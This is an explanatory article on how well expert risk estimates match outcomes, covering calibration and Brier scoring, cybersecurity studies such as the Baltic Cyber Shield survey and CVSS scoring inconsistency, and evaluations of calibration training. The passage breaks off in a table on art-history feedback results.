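# How accurate expert risk estimates have been in cybersecurity and AI

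## What it means for a risk estimate to be accurate

Security risk estimation means putting numbers on how often damaging incidents will happen and how much they will cost. In a typical estimate, a company's security team says there is a 5% chance that criminals will lock the company's files and demand payment next year (a ransomware incident), and that such an incident would cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Many of these numbers come from experts because records of past incidents are limited. Organisations now ask experts the same questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human supervision.

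That sentence contains two claims. The 5% concerns loss event frequency, the expected number of damaging incidents in a year. (A chance and an expected number differ slightly, since a firm can suffer two incidents in one year, but at 5% the difference is too small to matter.) The dollar range concerns loss magnitude, the cost of an incident if one occurs. The team has not said how sure it is that the cost will fall inside that range. Murphy and Winkler (1974) made the same complaint in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* about forecasts such as "between 70 and 76 degrees". A forecaster may be almost certain of that range in settled weather and give it only even odds in changeable weather, and the listener cannot tell which. Suppose the team is 90% sure of its dollar range.

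A year without an incident does little to show whether the team's 5% estimate was right, because teams that had said 1% or 20% would also have expected one. The probability of such a year is 0.95 if the true chance of an incident is 5%, and 0.80 if it is 20%. An incident would be stronger evidence, because it is four times as likely at 20% as at 5%, but events with a 5% chance do happen. The cost range is harder to check. At a 5% chance, about nineteen years in twenty have no incident, and so no cost to compare with the range. Even if an incident occurs and its cost of $12 million falls outside the range, a 90% range is supposed to miss one time in ten.

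Accuracy is a property of a series of estimates. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, point out that one false proposition does not discredit the person who gave it a probability of 0.7. If that person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, the estimates were far too high.

### Scoring probabilities

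Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated estimator gives many events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. To check calibration, an analyst groups many estimates by similar probability and calculates what share of each group came true. The estimator is overconfident if only 70% of the events in the 80% group happened, and underconfident if 95% did.

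Good calibration can be very cheap. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being male. Half of newborns are male, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, and has told the parents nothing. The same trick works in security. If ransomware hits 5% of firms each year, an analyst who says 5% for every firm has perfect calibration and no idea which firms are in danger. The analyst lacks resolution, which is how well estimates separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not. (Psychologists often call it discrimination.)

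The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. For the analyst who says 5% about everyone, one firm in twenty contributes an error of 0.95² and the other nineteen contribute 0.05² each:

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

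The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by announcing a probability they did not believe. Squared error has that property. If an event has a 5% chance, announcing a probability q scores 0.0475 + (q − 0.05)² on average, which is lowest when q is 5%. Brier's own version also counted the error on "no rain", so for yes-or-no events it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure. On that scale, the ten rain forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

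The meteorologist Allan Murphy later showed how to take the score apart, in a formula that Lichtenstein and colleagues set out:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the event's base rate, so it is the same for every estimator. At a base rate of 5%, it is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Calculating the other two terms requires grouping the estimates by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of the group that had the event. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall base rate. The table below shows the terms for five imaginary analysts who assess the same 1,000 firms in a year when ransomware hits 50 of them. In the last two rows, 200 of the firms are badly exposed and suffer 40 of the 50 incidents.

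| What the analyst says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every firm | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0% for every firm | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 10% for every firm | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 20% for the 200 exposed firms, 1.25% for the rest | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0419 |
| 50% for the 200 exposed firms, 1.25% for the rest | 0.0180 | 0.0056 | 0.0599 |

The analyst in the bottom row knows exactly which firms are exposed but still scores worse than the analyst in the top row, who knows nothing about the firms and says 5% for all of them. Anyone with the bottom-row analyst's track record can fairly easily correct the estimates by reading "50%" as 20%. A similar adjustment would not help the top-row analyst, who needs to learn something about the firms.

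The second and third rows show a more serious problem with using Brier scores for rare events. An estimate that ransomware never occurs receives the same small penalty as an estimate of 10%, which is twice the true rate. Yet an insurer that priced its policies on the 0% estimate would go bankrupt, while one that used 10% would only lose customers. A Brier score of 0.05 also looks excellent next to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% always earns, but achieving it takes no skill when the event is this rare. The score is informative only when compared with that of a constant forecast at the base rate.

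### Scoring ranges

A cost estimate given as a range needs a different test from a probability, which analysts can compare with whether the event happened. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of an estimator's ranges that contain the true value. For ranges given with 90% confidence, the hit rate should be close to 90%.

A calibrated person who gives twenty 90% ranges should expect 18 of them to contain the true value, but will get exactly 18 only about 29% of the time. The score will be between 17 and 19 roughly 75% of the time, a perfect 20 about 12% of the time, and 14 or fewer about 1% of the time. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial training course that teaches a similar rule, that calibrated people typically score between 17 and 19 out of twenty and anyone who scores below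 14 is probably overconfident.

Even with 20 questions, the test reliably catches only severe overconfidence. If 14 or fewer is a failing score, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time will fail about 98 tests out of 100, but someone whose ranges contain it 80% of the time will fail only about 20.

The test is meant to detect overprecision, which means giving ranges so narrow that they miss more often than stated. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other things called overconfidence. These are overestimation, as when a student thinks she got five quiz answers right but got three, and overplacement, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. People can also underestimate themselves on easy tasks and rank themselves too low on hard ones, but overprecision is much more persistent. Moore and Healy report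 that people's 90% ranges on questions such as the length of the Nile contain the answer less than half the time. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, gives a slightly higher figure of "as little as 50%". Early studies that asked for 98% ranges had similar results. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

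However, a good hit rate doesn't prove that an estimator knows anything. An estimator could give eighteen ranges from one dollar to a trillion and two ranges one dollar wide, and score the ideal 18 hits out of 20. The problem is the same as in the example of the doctor and the newborns, and the remedy is similar. Judging the estimator requires checking the width of the ranges as well as the hits, and comparing the ranges with those that past records alone would give.

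The 1% figure assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. This is roughly true of trivia questions, if the examiner has not picked too many with surprising answers. It is not true of estimates of next year's ransomware costs at twenty firms, because a general rise in ransom demands would push many of the costs above their estimated ranges together. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a rational estimator who learns every earlier outcome before making the next estimate should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the estimator should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if the events are independent. Many misses in a bad year for the whole industry are therefore weaker evidence against an estimator than the same number of independent misses.

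### Why weather forecasters do well

Weather forecasters get that feedback, and they are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, wanted a number attached to every prediction. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) examined results from routine forecasting and from experiments, and concluded that forecasters gave reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Later writers often cite Murphy and Winkler's longer review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), for this finding.

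Murphy and Winkler's 1974 experiment tested this for ranges. Four forecasters at the Denver weather office, with 18 to 31 years in the job, predicted high and low temperatures over about seven months. Two of them built 50% and 75% ranges from even-odds judgments. They first named a temperature that the reading was equally likely to fall above or below, then split the values below it into two equally likely parts, and so on outwards. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the reading 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. The ranges were also much narrower than those derived from five years of Denver records, so the forecasters did not achieve these rates by making their ranges wide.

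The other two forecasters instead assigned probabilities to ranges of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and those probabilities were considerably too high. Only two people used each method, and one of the fixed-width forecasters forecast temperatures 1.5 degrees too low on average, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the method. But it suggests that long experience does not guarantee accurate probabilities when the form of the question changes.

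Lichtenstein and colleagues thought weather forecasters were well calibrated likely because they work with probabilities every day, though for temperature ranges they could not rule out training, special instructions or something about temperature itself. Kelly and Mandel list racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as well calibrated too. This fits the practice explanation, since all three groups find out quickly how their judgments turned out.

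In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that real skill requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, or feedback won't help, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues. Whether these conditions hold depends more on the task than on the person. Weather forecasters, for example, do better at routine temperature and rain than at hail.

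Yearly ransomware estimates are hard to check and hard to learn from. A forecaster who gives a rain probability every working day has more than 200 results by the end of the year, each known within a day or so, while a security team that makes a yearly estimate has one. If the risk is 5% a year, the team will wait twenty years, on average, for its first incident, so checking the estimate requires pooling records from many firms. Those results are also uncertain, because an undetected intrusion looks the same in the records as no intrusion, and the final cost may take years to settle. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, which makes the patterns an expert might have learned less reliable.

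Another difference that seems to matter as much as these is that a warning of an attack can affect whether the attack happens, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. A security team that warns of an attack may get the money to prevent it. A quiet year is then equally consistent with the estimate having been too high and with the spending having worked.

This does not mean that security people are poor estimators of everything. Much of their work gives quick results, such as how many staff will click on this month's test phishing email or how long a software fix will take to install, and the conditions for estimating these are similar to the weather office's. Estimating rare, expensive incidents is more like forecasting hail, and those are the estimates boards and insurers mostly want.

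Experts' risk estimates might be improved in three ways. In calibration training, people practise stating probabilities and ranges, usually on general-knowledge questions, and get the rapid feedback that their jobs don't provide. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to put the same questions to several experts and combine their answers. Some versions give more weight to experts who did better on test questions from their own field. Quantitative risk models break an estimate into parts, such as how often attackers try and how often they succeed, and calculate the overall risk using numbers from experts or records for each part.

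## How security practitioners' estimates compare with what was observed

Very few researchers have compared security experts' estimates with what later happened. More have measured how much experts disagree with one another or how confident they feel, since neither requires waiting for an attack. Inaccuracy, inconsistency and overconfidence are different faults. An estimate is inaccurate if it is far from the rate later observed. Experts are inconsistent if they give different answers to the same question, or if one expert's answer changes from month to month for no reason. They are overconfident if they are right less often than they expect. If ten experts all give 60% to an event with a 5% chance, they are consistent but inaccurate, and they may not feel confident in their estimates.

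### Estimates before a cyber defence exercise

The most direct comparison comes from Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise managed from Tallinn. A red team of sixteen attacked computer networks modelled on critical infrastructure, and six blue teams of six to ten people defended them. Before the exercise, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked the players to estimate how likely remote code execution attacks were to succeed (*Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, 2011). In these attacks, an attacker gets a machine elsewhere on the network to run the attacker's own instructions. Fifteen people completed the survey, apparently all from the defending teams.

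Each respondent gave a percentage for each of eight scenarios. In all of them, the attacker could connect to the target machine and had an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw on that machine. The scenarios differed in whether the attacker also had user access to the service, whether the flaw was of Medium or High severity, and whether the machine used non-executable memory, which prevents code stored in areas meant for data from running. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

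| User access | Severity of flaw | Memory protection | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | On | 85.6% | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Yes | High | Off | 81.2% | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Yes | Medium | On | 74.6% | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Yes | Medium | Off | 65.7% | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| No | High | On | 54.7% | 25.4 | 3.1 |
| No | High | Off | 52.3% | 30.2 | 3.3 |
| No | Medium | On | 42.9% | 21.7 | 3.1 |
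| No | Medium | Off | 43.7% | 28.5 | 3.3 |

User access raised the estimates by about 28 points on average, and a flaw rated High rather than Medium raised them by about 12. In three of the four pairs, the attacker's estimated odds were slightly better with the protection on than off, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Holm and colleagues suggest that attackers could adapt their exploits to get around the protection, which would explain why it made no difference but not why it would help the attacker.

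Respondents also seem to have barely noticed when a question became harder. Without user access, the spread of their answers more than doubled, but their average confidence fell only from 3.4 to 3.2. Differences between the scenarios account for a little over a third of the variation across all 120 answers, and differences between respondents account for the rest.

The spread of the estimates also sets a minimum for their error. When several people answer one question, their average squared error equals the variance of their answers plus the squared distance between their mean and the truth. The spread was widest for a High flaw with no user access and no memory protection, where the typical (root-mean-square) error was at least 29 points, whatever the attackers' actual success rate. For the scenario in the top row of the table, the minimum is only 8 points, but close agreement doesn't mean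 the estimates were accurate. If attackers had succeeded half the time in that scenario, the typical error would have been about 36 points.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, then compared the estimates with attacks carried out during the exercise. They concluded that experts generally give "fairly inaccurate advice" when the questions are as abstract as these were. The respondents knew the network, but the questions did not specify the service, the software version or the attacker's skill. Someone who knows exactly how to break into one unpatched file server may still have no good way to estimate an average across every machine on a network. In discussions after the exercise, respondents asked to be able to answer with probability distributions instead of single numbers, which suggests that they also found such averages hard to estimate.

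One exercise with fifteen respondents is weak evidence, and the observed rates depend on this red team's skill. A stronger team would have raised those rates, making the same estimates look lower by comparison. Holm and colleagues doubted that the numbers would apply to other networks. They also concluded that a prediction model built from the estimates would probably be better if it gave more weight to respondents with more expertise.

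### Which experts to believe

To use that advice, an organisation needs a way to tell who has expertise. Respondents to the survey had rated their own, with answers ranging from "no expertise" to "very high". Employers tend to look at years in the job. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, tested both signs and a third, how closely a person agreed with the other experts. They compared each sign with people's calibration in four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity, with 271 people in total.

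Only agreement with other experts helped identify well-calibrated estimators. Its correlation with calibration averaged 0.407 across the four surveys, while neither experience nor self-rated knowledge had a significant correlation. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable than others also tended to be more experienced, so the two measures partly overlap. Weighting estimates by expertise may well help, but not if expertise is judged by experience or self-rated knowledge. A more promising measure is an expert's score on questions with known answers, which is the basis of performance weighting. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) used a structured technique for combining experts' judgments on the same type of attack.

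A correlation of 0.407 is modest, and agreement accounts for about a sixth of the variation in calibration. When there is no way to test the experts, that justifies giving a lone outlier less weight, but not ignoring them.

Agreement among experts is a good sign only if their middle estimate is close to the truth. Suppose nine experts put the chance of an attack between 40% and 50%, the tenth expert puts it at 10%, and the true figure is 5%. Ranking them by how closely they agree with the group would put the most accurate expert last. This is most likely when the experts share their sources, or when attackers have changed their methods and everyone's experience is out of date.

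Shared sources seem to be common. In *Sources of security risk information*, de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2025) listed 17 sources and asked security professionals which ones they used. Professionals relied most on other experts, then on their own experience. If ten people took their number from the same respected colleague, their agreement is little more evidence than that colleague's opinion alone. The four surveys in which Holm and colleagues tested agreement had to concern observable events, because calibration could not otherwise be measured. Organisations most need a substitute for calibration when they cannot observe the event, and nobody knows whether agreement correlates with calibration in those cases.

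### What ready-made attacks achieved

Many people in security believe that automated tools have reduced hacking to following instructions and pushing buttons. Holm and Sommestad (2017) tested this in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, using a cyber range, an isolated network built for experiments. They scanned 204 vulnerable machines with an automated tool and made 1,223 attempts with exploits matched to the flaws it reported. Eight attempts (0.7%) succeeded, all using the same exploit for an old Windows flaw. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not tune them.

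This 0.7% is not directly comparable with the 43% to 86% from the exercise, so the gap does not show that the fifteen respondents were wrong by a factor of sixty or more. They were not asked about novices, and the red team could choose its targets and adapt when something failed. The respondents could also assume that the flaw existed, whereas vulnerability scanners sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

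Holm and Rodhe (2020), in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, repeated the test on 1,179 machines and added attacks on web browsers and other programs, with software simulating a user who clicks. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 succeeded, or 3.2%. The experimenters used the exploits as an unskilled attacker would, which reduced their chance of success. One exploit had 52 settings, most of which required a deep understanding of the target, and the experimenters left any setting that was not obvious at its default. The Windows exploit behind the eight earlier successes had 73 variants for different systems, including one for a Greek edition of Windows XP, and choosing the wrong variant usually makes an attack fail. When an exploit could not detect the right variant itself, the experimenters tried each in turn, so many of the attempts were bound to fail.

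Success rates also varied widely around the average. That same Windows exploit worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while EternalBlue, a later Windows exploit, worked in 33 of 236, and 157 of the 194 exploits never worked. An estimate of "the chance that an attack succeeds" is therefore hard to check unless the expert defines "attack". If 3% of attempts succeed, the chance of a break-in can exceed 3%, because an attacker who tries fifty exploits needs only one to work. Two experts who give 3% and 80% for the same machine may both be right if they define an attack differently.

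### Checking estimates against an organisation's own records

Experiments like these are expensive, and most organisations will never run one. They can more cheaply compare experts' estimates with numbers they already have. Ligaarden, Refsdal and Stølen (2012) did this at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, as part of a security risk analysis for a client. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* describes how they checked experts' likelihood estimates against indicators, which are measures calculated from historical data, and interviewed the client's experts about the process.

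An indicator can help check an estimate even if it does not measure the estimated event. Suppose experts expect twenty incidents a year in which someone outside the company reads confidential files on a lost laptop. If the company's help desk records only six lost laptops a year, either the estimate is too high or the records are incomplete. But the records would not confirm an estimate of two incidents, because zero or five would also fit.

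Such a check is only as reliable as its data. Ligaarden (2013), in *A Framework for Analyzing and Monitoring the Impact of Dependencies on Quality*, warns that data used to update a risk picture can be uncertain for many reasons, and that analysts must take its validity into account. People report lost laptops because they want replacements, but nobody reports an intrusion they haven't noticed, so the check works worst for the attacks that security teams find hardest to estimate. A single client's analysis can help one team catch some of its own errors, but it can't establish how accurate security experts are in general.

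### How far raters disagree

Disagreement is much easier to study than accuracy because the threats can be invented. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2018) made up a financial company with new software for paying suppliers, and wrote 23 threats to it. Fourteen researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated the severity of each threat and its probability over the next year. They came from several departments, and not all were security specialists. For probability, they chose one of five bands, from under 1% to over 50%.

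Karlzén and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between threats rather than raters. A value of 1 means it doesn't matter who does the rating, while 0 means a single rating is useless for telling one threat from another. For one rater's probability ratings of threats described in ordinary prose, the 95% confidence interval was 0.04 to 0.23. Agreement on severity was higher, at 0.22 to 0.55. Averaging the ratings of all fourteen raters raised the intervals to 0.38 to 0.81 for probability and 0.79 to 0.94 for severity.

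The probability figures understate how much the raters agreed. About 79% of the ratings, across both versions of the questionnaire, fell in the two lowest bands, which together cover 0% to 5%. When most threats get nearly the same rating, the agreement statistic can be low even if the raters mostly agree, because it depends on differences between threats. But the bands can also hide disagreement. Raters whose estimates are 1% and 5% can tick the same box, though one expects five times as many incidents as the other.

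Breaking each threat into parts, such as the attacker, the vulnerability and the asset, did not make raters agree more overall, although the researchers had hoped it would. When using the structured version, the three people with the highest self-rated expertise agreed more about severity than the others did, but three people are too few to base a procedure on.

There is more evidence on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard for rating the severity of software flaws. The "Medium" and "High" labels in the exercise come from CVSS. An evaluator chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether the attack requires a user to do something, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Different evaluators are supposed to reach the same score for the same flaw. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*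 with 196 CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years of experience with it.

Each participant scored four of eight flaws, most of which were very common types. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when someone visits. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Another metric, Scope, records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the flawed component itself. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for each of the five flaws the researchers examined. One participant compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

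Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one into a different severity category. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Because the same people rated the same flaws both times, differences in knowledge between people cannot explain these changes.

Years of CVSS experience made no difference to how well participants followed the official guidance, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with experience. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. The problem seems to be unclear definitions more than poor judgment, and clearer definitions might fix a good part of it.

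In these studies, accuracy usually means agreement with official answers, which are themselves judgments. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of evaluations differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. That result alone doesn't show whether the evaluators' ratings or the database's were more accurate.

In two studies, CVSS scores corresponded poorly to what attackers did. Holm and Rodhe describe a study of 34 successful break-ins during an international defence exercise, which found no strong correlation between CVSS-based measures and the time attackers needed. They also describe work by Allodi and Massacci, who used Symantec's records of attacks to compare ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Choosing by CVSS score reduced risk by about 4%, no better than choosing at random. Choosing flaws with a published demonstration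 exploit reduced it by up to 45%, and choosing flaws that appeared in criminals' exploit kits by up to 80%. So the scores would be a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use even if every evaluator agreed on them. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says the scores measure severity and that people should not use them to measure risk, but 56% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey used them in their risk assessments.

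### Confidence without information

De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023), in *Bias and noise in security risk assessments*, asked 166 professionals in physical security and cybersecurity what they knew when they assessed a risk and how they felt about the result. The respondents came from professional networks and conferences, so they are not a random sample. About 35% said they knew the exact likelihood of security events always or most of the time. This is surprising, because even an insurer with perfect records learns only the rate for a group of similar firms.

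Roughly two-thirds of respondents felt confident in their likelihood assessments always or most of the time, and nearly three-quarters felt this way about their consequence assessments. Confidence did not depend much on knowing the likelihoods exactly. Of the 80 respondents who said they knew them exactly only sometimes or never, 39 still felt confident most of the time. More experienced respondents felt confident slightly more often and were less likely to think extra information would help. Respondents with more formal education felt confident less often.

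De Wit and colleagues interpret these answers as signs of overconfidence. They may be right, but the survey cannot establish this because nobody compared the respondents' assessments with outcomes. Confidence can be justified even without exact information. For example, two of the Denver weather forecasters did not know the next day's temperature, but it fell within the ranges they gave about as often as they said it would.

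The survey revealed one error that can be detected without knowing what happened later. Some respondents estimated the chance that a pharmaceutical company would have intellectual property stolen in the coming year, and their average was 57%. Others estimated the chance that particular attackers would use a particular method to steal COVID-19 research, and their average was 70%. The higher average for the specific theft is an error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because every theft of that kind is also a theft of intellectual property.

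In a second pair of questions, about ransomware for the cybersecurity respondents and drug smuggling for the others, respondents estimated 56% for the general version and 58% for the specific one. The difference was not significant, but the added conditions should have lowered the estimate. Averaged over both pairs, the extra detail raised estimates by about 7 percentage points. In a third question, respondents saw a general and a specific description of an attacker side by side, and about 75% called the specific one more likely. Some may have taken the general option to exclude the specific one, but that cannot explain the result for the pharmaceutical company, where nobody saw both versions. A risk workshop that begins by writing vivid attack scenarios may therefore produce higher estimates simply because the scenarios are vivid.

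Estimates of the general theft ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle half between 32.5% and 80%. The question specified little beyond the industry, so respondents may have pictured very different companies, and part of this spread is probably not disagreement about risk. About two-thirds of respondents had completed security-specific training, but this did not correlate significantly with how confident they felt.

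## What calibration training changes

Calibration training makes people practise estimating, while an ordinary security course teaches them about attacks and defences. Trainers mostly use general-knowledge questions because they need dozens with known answers.

Calibration training could simply make people less confident, which helps only if they were overconfident. It could improve their calibration, raising their confidence where it was too low and lowering it where it was too high. It could also improve their resolution, which is their ability to tell which firms will suffer an attack. Employers want some of these effects to last and to apply to rare events at work. There is good evidence that training makes people less confident, but much less evidence for the rest.

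### How a course works

Hubbard Decision Research, Douglas Hubbard's consulting firm, sells an online course called Calibrated Probability Assessments. Kelly and Mandel describe it in detail. It has six video modules and takes three to four hours.

The course begins with a benchmark test. Trainees judge whether ten statements are true, such as that Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is, and say how confident they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For ten quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they also give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. They then see the correct answers, how many they got right compared with how many a calibrated person would have, and how earlier trainees did.

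Next they learn the equivalent-bet test, which is meant to reveal how sure they really are. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% confident in an answer. She imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. She keeps adjusting until she has no preference.

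Trainees apply the test to each end of a 90% range separately, at 95%. If a security manager's upper limit for the cost of a ransomware incident is $10 million, he should be indifferent between betting that the cost will be lower and spinning a wheel that wins 95% of the time. If he prefers the wheel, he is less than 95% sure of his limit, and it is too low. The test can help him choose a limit that matches his confidence, but it doesn't measure whether that confidence is justified.

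The course therefore adds a "premortem", a technique from Gary Klein in which trainees assume their answer is wrong, explain why it might be, and adjust it. They also learn to start with a range that is obviously too wide, say 1000 to 1900 for Shakespeare's birth, and cut the years that seem impossible. This is easier than widening a narrow range. Most people who apply the bet test to a range find that they prefer the wheel, but they still don't widen the range enough.

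Trainees take five more tests, with feedback after each, and by the end they have judged 100 statements and given 100 ranges. The final module encourages them to record and score their estimates at work. Those scores would show whether the course had helped them there, but keeping them is optional.

### The case for training security experts

Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend this training for security teams in "Calibrated Estimates", a chapter of their book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. They say research has established that most people, including cybersecurity experts, are bad at assigning probabilities but "can be trained to be very good at it".

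The book's first edition, from 2016, offers two kinds of evidence. One is the record of Hubbard's own courses, which had trained more than 1,000 people. About 80% of them were calibrated by the fifth test, another 10% had improved but were not yet calibrated, and 10% had not improved. The tests used the same kind of question the trainees had just practised, and a short test catches only severe overconfidence.

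The other evidence concerns real events. In January 1997, Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, an IT research firm, and asked them how likely each of 20 industry events was to happen by June, such as Intel's release of a faster Pentium chip. Sixteen chief information officers at client companies answered the same questions without training. The analysts were close to calibrated, while the clients were very overconfident.

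This is encouraging, because the events were real, they concerned the analysts' own industry, and the answers came months later. But Hubbard did not assign people to the two groups at random. Unlike the clients, the analysts made predictions about the IT industry for a living, so they may have been better calibrated before the training.

### Lower confidence or better calibration

Kelly and Mandel tested the course independently on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. One of the analysts' agencies already used the course and had asked for an evaluation. About a week before training and again shortly after, the analysts judged 20 statements about which of two cities had more people. They also gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities.

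Their ranges improved a great deal. The average results imply a hit rate of about 35% to 50% before the course and 65% to 75% after it. The effect sizes were 1.05 for calibration error and 1.17 for overconfidence, so the average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Those effects are large by the usual conventions, but even after the course the ranges missed far more often than the 10% they should have.

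The analysts were already underconfident on the true/false statements, and the course made them more so (an effect size of 0.37). Averaged over the two tests, their confidence was 12 percentage points lower than the share of statements they got right. Their calibration error on the statements also grew slightly, but that change could be due to chance.

If the course had given analysts a better sense of when they were right, their confidence in the statements should have risen. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the training had mainly made people less confident, whether or not they needed to be. They needed both kinds of question to see this, because the course looked highly effective on the ranges but harmful on the statements.

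The content of the course may explain the shift. Its scale for grading trainees has two levels of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and most of its examples concern overconfidence. In the premortem, trainees consider why an answer might be wrong, but no matching exercise has them consider why it might be right.

Analysts who improved more on ranges did not improve more on statements. The correlation between the two gains was −0.06, even though all the questions were about city populations. This also suggests that the analysts had not acquired a general skill, but the correlation might have been low even if they had, because twenty questions measure one person's calibration only roughly and the difference between two such scores is even less precise.

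All 70 analysts took the course, so there was no control group. Taking a second test on city populations might have helped by itself, but probably not enough to explain such a large improvement in the ranges, and it is hard to see why it would have made people more underconfident about the statements. A harder second test can't explain the underconfidence either. The analysts got slightly fewer statements right the second time (76% against 80%), which would have made them less underconfident if their confidence had stayed the same.

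A more serious limitation is that half the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course, when the instruction to start with wide ranges was still fresh.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) had a control group and a much larger sample. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges made 63,130 judgments about international affairs. Most were about facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants considered 90% likely to be true were true about 58% of the time. When participants said they were completely certain, they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

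Friedman randomly chose 689 participants to read a briefing before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing, which took two minutes to read on average, showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The briefed group scored better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.274 against 0.291, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to less certain answers.

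That is a good improvement for a two-minute briefing, but the briefed officials were still very overconfident. On average, they would have scored better, at 0.250, if they had answered 50% every time.

Their estimates were still informative, because statements they put at 90% were true far more often than statements they put at 10%, which were true 32% of the time. Reading their "90%" as a little under 60% and their "10%" as about 30% would have improved the estimates more than the briefing did. An organisation that keeps its experts' old estimates can make such corrections without training anyone, provided the new questions resemble the old ones.

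Friedman also found that participants tended to overestimate the chance that a given statement was true, an error that a warning about overconfidence does not directly address. For 280 questions, some participants estimated the chance that a statement was true, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance of the opposite. The two average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. A security team could check for this error by asking some people for the chance of a breach next year and others for the chance of no breach.

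### Knowing more about the subject

Neither experiment showed people getting better at separating true statements from false ones. Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and resolution improve together. They showed 84 students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to date. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods.

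Stone and Opel then randomly divided the students into three groups. For 45 minutes, one group received individual advice and graphs of their own calibration, another heard a lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 more slides.

| What students did between the tests | Overconfidence on hard slides (points) | Overconfidence on easy slides (points) | Resolution on hard slides |
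|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
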